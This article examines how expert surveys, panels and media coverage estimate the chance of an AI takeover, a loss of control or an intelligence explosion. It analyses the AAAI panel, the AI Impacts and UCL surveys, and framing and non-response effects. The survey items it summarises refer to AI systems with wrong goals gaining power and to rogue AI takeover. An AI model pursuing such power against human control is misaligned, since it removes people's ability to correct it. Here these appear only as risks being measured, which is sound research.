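# Expert opinion, public opinion and media alarm about AI takeover and the singularity, and how expert rankings are made

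## The claim that experts are calmer than the media, and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast, usually by improving itself, that human prediction and control fail. Commentators often say that AI specialists think such a period, or any loss of human control over AI, far less likely than the media suggest. A close relative of the claim appeared in The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026), which drew on Stanford University's yearly AI Index and described a growing distance between optimistic experts and an anxious public. (Optimism about AI in general is not the same as a low estimate of losing control of it, but readers easily take one for the other.)

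Who is right matters because governments rely on expert opinion about AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI, giving its developers' warnings as the reason. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, report critics' complaint that talk of uncontrollable machines draws money and regulatory effort away from present harms, such as the market power of large technology companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that nobody could learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe. A government that plans for a machine takeover is neglecting better uses of its time if specialists are calm for good reasons, but being reassured is the harmful mistake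 if the calm comes from how somebody chose the specialists or worded the question.

### Events that people run together

In most accounts, human-level AI comes first. Fisher and Severini use the common name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. The AI Impacts surveys, which poll published AI researchers, use a stricter standard called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

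An intelligence explosion is a further step. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Human-level AI does not guarantee this loop, which requires each generation of machines to speed up the search for improvements by more than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

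Good also did not assume that an intelligence explosion would be a disaster. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this runaway the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as a point where our existing models of the world stop working, and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He listed physical extinction as one of several possible results, and also described how the runaway might not happen. If engineers could not automate design work, hardware progress would level off, though computers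 would still be very powerful. Later writers used the term more broadly. Fisher and Severini mention a count of at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity, so a researcher who tells a pollster that "the singularity" is unlikely may be rejecting any one of them.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. It could follow an intelligence explosion, or it could happen gradually as people hand over one decision after another. "AI takeover" means that AI systems hold decisive power. An intelligence explosion could go badly even without a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover among several "grand challenges", which also include highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power.

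Risks also differ in scale. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Existential catastrophes include extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. People often quote a "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without saying which of these outcomes the person had in mind.

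In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI this century, a 20 per cent chance that humans lose control if it arrives, and a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies if humans lose control. Multiplying the first two gives an 18 per cent chance of loss of control, and multiplying all three gives a 4.5 per cent chance of extinction by that route. If every loss of control is permanent, the forecaster's P(doom) is 18 per cent under the broad definition and 4.5 per cent under the narrow one, although the forecaster is nearly sure that human-level AI is coming.

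The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a view like this. According to Fisher and Severini, he expects the singularity in the mid-2040s and welcomes it as humanity's "destiny", a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. On this view, the singularity is near but is not expected to end in extinction.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 report in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. Those researchers were judging one route to human-level AI. A respondent could doubt that route and still think human-level AI would be very dangerous.

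### The calm panels and the 2023 statement

The claim that experts are calmer than the media has a credible origin in a panel of AI researchers. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers, convened the panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of the field. In its published charge to the panel, AAAI named Good, Vinge and popular films about machines out of control, and asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety. The 25 members included some of the best-known researchers of the time. They talked for months by email and telephone, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

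In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report as the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these fears noted that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes, and suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were.

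This is almost the modern form of the claim, and it comes from people well placed to judge the technology of 2009. But the report puts three different events into one sentence and gives no probabilities or count of how many members were sceptical of each. Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better, which fits poorly with the advice to tell outsiders that it was improbable. The mood of the time probably had some influence too, since Horvitz and Selman mention that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

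Horvitz's next project was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford, which commissions a report from a new panel every five years. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", contrary to "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press". Its overview went further, saying that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

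The report's 17 panel members considered life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses, so "imminent" in their finding covers about 14 years. The report was also not wholly independent of the AAAI panel, because five of the 17 (Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe) had sat on that panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw the 17.

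News outlets reported this reassurance as readily as fears about AI. A typical Digital Trends headline was *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. GeekWire contrasted the finding with the worries of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In 2016, one could still describe researchers as calm and celebrities as alarmed.

The claim that experts are calmer than the media became much harder to defend on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers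 had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

At least five members of the sceptical 2008–09 panel signed the statement: both chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman, and Sheila McIlraith, Michael Wellman and David McAllester, who had led the panel's group on control. Their signatures do not show that they had changed their minds, because the statement gives no probability or date and does not mention a singularity or a takeover. It was compatible with putting the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, and with the views of Kurzweil, who also signed. The panel had already called for more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems in its 2009 report. The signatures do show that prominent experts were now a source of the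 alarm themselves.

People strengthened the wording as they repeated it, starting with the organisers. The statement calls for equal priority, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Michigan Public (2023) told its audience that experts wanted limits on AI so that it would not "take control over humans or destroy the world". Guterres, in remarks quoted by Fisher and Severini, said scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini object that this presented a single expert view when the field was divided over whether AGI would transform society at all and, separately, over whether the change would do harm.

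Specialists have continued to issue warnings. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even the tone of the AI100 series has changed. A notice of its third report, on the page for Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

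### Who counts as an expert

An invited panel or an open letter cannot show what share of specialists holds a view, because organisers pick the panellists and people decide for themselves whether to sign a letter. Researchers try to estimate that share with surveys, but they must first decide whom to ask.

"Expert" may mean a published AI researcher, who knows how the systems work but may have spent no time on the question of extinction. It may mean a safety specialist, who has spent years on that question, quite possibly because the danger already seemed large. It may also mean company staff, who see systems before the public does and have money at stake, or skilled forecasters, who have a measured record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, but need not know much about AI. These groups overlap, and lists that sort people into them can be odd. For example, the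 Center for AI Safety lists a director of marketing science under "AI Scientists" and the lead researcher of AI Impacts under "Other Notable Figures".

Detailed knowledge of present systems may also settle little about an AGI that nobody has built, as Fisher and Severini argue. They cite Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament, and that his own worry comes partly from being "mildly depressed".

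The claim compares experts with the public and the news media. Members of the public can answer the same questions as experts, though rarely with the same background. Newspapers don't produce their own estimates of the probability of extinction, so anyone who says that the media exaggerate has to measure news stories in some other way, such as by counting how many mention catastrophe or asking readers what they believe afterwards. The 2009 and 2016 reports also brought films and novels into the argument, but these are not evidence of what reporters write.

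### Probabilities, dates, ratings and ranks

Even when the event and the people are settled, studies collect four kinds of answer, and they do not convert into one another.

The probability of an event means little without a deadline, since "five per cent by 2100" and "five per cent by 2030" are very different opinions. A forecast date is usually the year by which a person thinks the event will have reached a set chance of happening, often 50 per cent. Somebody who thinks the event will probably never happen has no such year to give, and a single answer of "never" makes it impossible to calculate an average date.

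A rating places an item on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for concern. The steps on the scale have no fixed size, so a 4 does not mean twice as much concern as a 2. Ratings of concern also combine how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so a person who thinks extinction has a 1 per cent chance might reasonably rate it a 5.

A rank gives the order of risks but not their probabilities. If a workshop ranks loss of control seventh out of ten AI risks, the six above it might be near-certainties such as fraud, and loss of control could still have a probability of 10 per cent. The top item on a list of remote dangers might have a probability of one in a million.

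Somebody then has to summarise the many answers in one number. In an invented example, five experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 84 per cent. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, which is 5 per cent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, which is 20 per cent. Four of the five experts gave a figure below the mean. If the last expert had answered 14 instead of 84, the mean would drop to 6 per cent and the median would stay the same.

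The median better describes a typical respondent, and one careless answer can hardly shift it. But a minister who trusts all five experts equally, and has no other information, should act on the mean, a probability of 20 per cent, because each answer, including the 84, then gets a fifth of the weight. A journalist could truthfully write of these five experts that the typical one sees a 5 per cent risk, that on average they see a 20 per cent risk, or that two in five put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Readers could not tell from any of these statements that one expert answered 0 and another 84.

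## Surveys that ask researchers for dates and probabilities

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at the University of Oxford, emailed a short questionnaire about the future of AI to about 550 people. Their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. About half of those who answered Michie's question on a "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

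Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is much less demanding than the AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI. They then divided 100 per cent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

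| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

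The "one in three" chance of a bad outcome in Müller and Bostrom's abstract is the sum of the 13 per cent for "on balance bad" and the 18 per cent in the bottom row, or 31 per cent. This is an average of probabilities, so it does not mean that a third of the experts expected things to go badly.

The overall figures also depend heavily on who replied. More than two-fifths of the answers came from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised, and whose participants were committed to building general AI. The most cited authors, the group closest to what most people mean by leading AI specialists, gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 8 per cent, a third of the figure from the AGI conferences. The dates exclude everyone who ticked "never", which 28 people did for the 90 per cent question.

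People who thought the whole subject misguided may have ignored the email. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out what non-respondents believed, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did. None of their answers suggested that non-respondents expected HLMI especially late, but three answers are too few to show much.

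### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, avoided part of this problem by writing to people who had recently published at particular conferences or in particular journals, instead of choosing experts individually. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 results, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

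The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions of AI risk would not affect whether they took part. In a pilot, the team offered one small group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50. After several reminders, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent.

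Software randomly assigned each respondent to one of many branches of the questionnaire, so no one saw all of it. This kept the survey to about 16 minutes and let the team test several wordings of the same question. Because the wordings were assigned at random, a large gap between the answers to two versions must come from the questions and not from the respondents. When both versions ask about the same thing, researchers call this gap a framing effect.

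The main split was in how respondents were asked about dates. Half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of HLMI, and the other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

To combine the two halves, the team turned each person's three pairs into a smooth curve showing the probability that HLMI has arrived by any given time. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100 per cent. Its formula is

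$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability of arrival within $t$ years, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total come to 1.

Take an invented respondent who answers 5, 20 and 50 years. (These were in fact the median answers in the fixed-probabilities half, as Adamczewski (2024) shows in a re-analysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*) A computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

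$$(F(5)-0.1)^2 + (F(20)-0.5)^2 + (F(50)-0.9)^2$$

The best-fitting values are a $k$ of about 1.6 and a $\theta$ of about 15.7 years. The curve passes through 9.6, 50.5 and 89.5 per cent at the three dates, within about half a percentage point of the respondent's answers. Analysts can then use it to estimate answers to questions the respondent wasn't asked. For example, the curve implies a 24 per cent chance of HLMI within 10 years and an 82 per cent chance within 40.

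A second invented respondent, from the fixed-years half, gives that half's median answers of 10 per cent within 10 years, 30 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 40. Averaging the two respondents' curves at each date gives about 40 per cent after 20 years and about two-thirds after 40. The average crosses 50 per cent between 25 and 30 years out, so the joint forecast for a survey in 2023 is a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by about 2050, though neither person named that date. AI Impacts pooled 1,714 people's answers in the same way.

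The fit is sometimes worse than this, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers. It can match any two of a person's answers exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave an event a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 per cent. But the pooled forecast barely changed when Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points.

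### Two questions about automation, 69 years apart

The pooled forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether HLMI would be feasible, not whether anybody would adopt it, and to assume that science continued "without major negative disruption". A separate random group of 774 people answered about the "full automation of labor", meaning that somebody could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

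| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Respondents expect full automation to become feasible 69 years after HLMI, which is very odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. The gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample, and Adamczewski found it again with a different method of fitting and pooling.

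Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have mistakenly predicted when employers would actually replace workers. The order of the questions also differed. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

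The instruction about disruption seems too weak to explain much of the gap, since respondents would have to think it very likely that some disaster will hold back science for decades. The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Respondents who have just named the job they think hardest to automate can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable soon, whereas "every task" doesn't bring any particular job to mind. AI Impacts could test this by putting the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

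Whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities also had a large effect. Forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance of HLMI after 17 years when respondents supplied the years, and after 34 when they supplied the probabilities. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate.

Respondents also disagree widely. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0 per cent and another near 100, so almost no one gave an answer close to the pooled figure of around one half. Adamczewski merged the two automation questions and used the median curve instead of the mean, which gave a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Even then, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1 to 60 per cent for 2048.

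Writers can make AI sound close by quoting the 2023 preprint's 2047 forecast or remote by quoting its 2116 forecast, but they mostly quote the earlier one, which is for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the preprint and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Answers on the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

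AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the 299 answers. Nine per cent chose "quite likely" (a probability above 80 per cent), 20 per cent "likely", 24 per cent "about even chance", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 23 per cent "quite unlikely" (20 per cent or less). In total, 47 per cent thought the argument was probably wrong and 29 per cent thought it was probably right, while the median answer was "about even chance". As a group, the respondents did not endorse the argument, but they were far from the "overall skepticism" that Horvitz and Selman recorded in 2009.

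Other respondents were asked to assume that HLMI already existed and to estimate the probability of certain changes within a set time. Their median probability of a dramatic speed-up in technology, for example tenfold, was 20 per cent within two years of HLMI and 80 per cent within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. The typical respondent therefore thought a sudden jump unlikely but expected a very large change within thirty years of HLMI. These medians had hardly changed since 2016.

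None of these questions mentions losing control, so "quite likely" need not be a worried answer.

### What respondents said about extinction

Two parts of the survey covered the worst outcomes. In one, every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, much as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Across 2,704 answers, the median probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent.

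Near the end of the survey, each person also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | n | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
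| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On these three questions, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

The middle row is the most relevant to AI takeover. Its median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction through AI of any kind, which is contradictory, because the first is one case of the second and cannot be more probable. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 10 and 5 per cent. Wording alone can therefore produce a difference of five points, so a gap between, say, a 5 per cent median here and an 8 per cent median in another study is too small to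 tell us much.

The question covers only a loss of control that ends in extinction or something as bad and as lasting, so these figures also don't measure how likely respondents thought loss of control was by itself. People who expect humans to lose control and then recover it, or to live comfortably under the machines' management, might reasonably have answered zero.

Other results from the same survey are less alarming. When 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 per cent thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh in the published order, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. Of 671 people asked why others worry about future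 risks from AI, 55 per cent said the worry was due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

A journalist could accurately report from these answers that AI researchers think the public is worried about the wrong things for bad reasons, but the report would be incomplete. Researchers from the same sample, when asked directly, typically gave at least a one-in-twenty chance of an existential catastrophe. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can think that most public fears rest on confusion and still believe there is a serious danger the public has not understood.

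### The critics and the replies

In January 2024, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people in and around the field.

One objection to the survey is that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the field's agenda. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can recalculate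 the results. Funders could more plausibly influence the choice of topics than the numbers, and a survey with several questions on extinction does get more headlines about extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and that some told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He is right about the question on long-run effects and some of those on the intelligence explosion. But the three extinction questions in the table above did not assume this, so a respondent who thought HLMI impossible could answer zero. The medians for these three questions were no lower. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions specified no mechanism by which humanity would die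 out. That is a fair description, and it means the answers are closer to overall impressions than to the careful risk analysis Dietterich would prefer.

The most serious worry is non-response bias, which arises when the people who didn't answer hold different views from those who did. Here non-respondents outnumber respondents by more than five to one, so a fairly small difference would change the headline result. About 58 per cent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. If fewer than about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everybody invited would fall below 5 per cent.

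AI Impacts points out that a rate of 15 per cent is not low for a survey of this size. (A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got 4 per cent.) That is true but doesn't remove the problem, since a normal response rate can still go with a biased sample. The team's own checks are more informative:

- They looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among the respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with people's answers about HLMI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group.
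- They checked whether people left on reaching the alarming questions. Few did, and 95 per cent of those who answered anything got to the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5 per cent.
- They separated people by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent had thought about them "a great deal". Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5 per cent on the extinction questions, and those who had thought "a lot" or more gave 9 per cent.

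The last check is the best evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. People who had barely considered the matter gave the same median answer as respondents overall, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise alarm. Other kinds of bias are still possible. For example, researchers who find all long-range forecasting silly might decline to take part, whatever they think of AI. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

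Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had done. They did respond less often, with invitees who had more than 1,000 citations 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48 per cent of those with 20 years or more in their field and 58 per cent of all respondents. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and the survey data can't rule out that this affected the results. Opinions at the four venues added in 2023 resembled those at the original two, but all six mainly publish technical work.

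Asking people for a percentage may also lead them to form an opinion they didn't have before. Members of the public in one forecasting tournament gave answers nearly a million times lower when the organisers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that those who have thought most about the subject give higher figures. Her reply deals with rounding, but leaves open whether people faced with a blank box for a percentage tend to choose numbers that feel modest, like 5 or 10. Nobody has yet tried the lightning comparison on a large sample of AI researchers.

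Headlines that reported the 5 per cent median as a 5 per cent chance that AI "wipes out" humanity had a simpler fault, which Grace also acknowledges. Respondents were asked about extinction or comparable disempowerment together, and some wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

### The 2023 forecasts in late 2026

All of these answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The 50 per cent date for HLMI had already moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months since the previous survey. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ*, written after the journal version of the 2023 paper came out, still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers appear to be the latest published in the series.

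Some of the forecasts can already be checked. Respondents estimated when AI would reach 39 narrower milestones, counting a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could make an AI do it within a year. Grace and colleagues report that the pooled forecasts gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model unaided. Those forecasts look sound, or slightly cautious, because by December 2026 the best public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

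The forecasts for mathematics were much too late. Respondents gave AI a 50 per cent chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, which was then 27 years away. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

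The survey's wording required the AI to work "without more input from humans", and it is debatable how far each of these cases meets that condition. Even so, respondents gave such a result an even chance of arriving by 2050, but several arrived within about three years.

A related milestone was for AI to routinely come up with and prove theorems worthy of top journals. Respondents expected this to take 22 years, until 2045. This milestone is harder to score because proofs of famous conjectures show that AI can prove theorems, but not that it can choose which ones are worth proving.

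HLMI has not arrived. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3 per cent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is far short of every task, and freelance work on a computer rarely includes manual jobs such as wiring a house, which respondents put 17 years away. The forecast of a 10 per cent chance by 2027 is consistent with this, since it left a 90 per cent chance that HLMI would take longer.

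The mathematical milestones were probably reached together because of the same improvements in AI reasoning, so these early results may reflect one large mistake by respondents rather than several. Researchers have also made forecasts that were too early. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 and again later, forecasts for 15 had moved further into the future by 2023.

The error matters for the probabilities of extinction, though it doesn't show whether they were too high or too low. A typical respondent who wrote "5 per cent" in 2023 also thought AI was decades away from solving the great problems of mathematics, and may have assumed there would be decades to make such systems safe.

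## How a different question or a different group of experts changes the answer

AI Impacts got its median of 5 per cent by asking researchers directly about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk, and contrasts this with the subject's prominence in the media and in policy.

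### An open question about worry

The UCL team found its researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers by 165,226 authors, posted between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. The team picked 99,516 of the authors at random, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment.

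Of those invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 sets of answers. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started, but the analysed answers came from about 4.3 per cent of the people invited. Just over three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and they came from 92 countries, though the questionnaire was only in English.

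The question about people's greatest worry received 3,718 written answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. The team reduced these to 51, then coded all the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
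| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
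| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk came 16th in the full list, but its position depends on how the coders defined the categories. They counted "Rogue AI taking over" as existential risk, but counted a worry about trusting high-stakes decisions to AI that might not share our interests as alignment and control. They could have put an answer from someone afraid of an AI takeover in either category, or in one of the last three in the table.

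Merging existential risk with alignment and control would give between 4.0 and 7.4 per cent, depending on how many answers fell into both categories. At 7.4 per cent, the merged category would rank fourth, just above jobs. Merging the last five categories in the table would give at most 12 per cent. Merging would also enlarge the leading category, since nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So the 3 per cent understates worry about losing control, but no merging of categories would show that a majority shared this worry. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group wrote about control or alignment.

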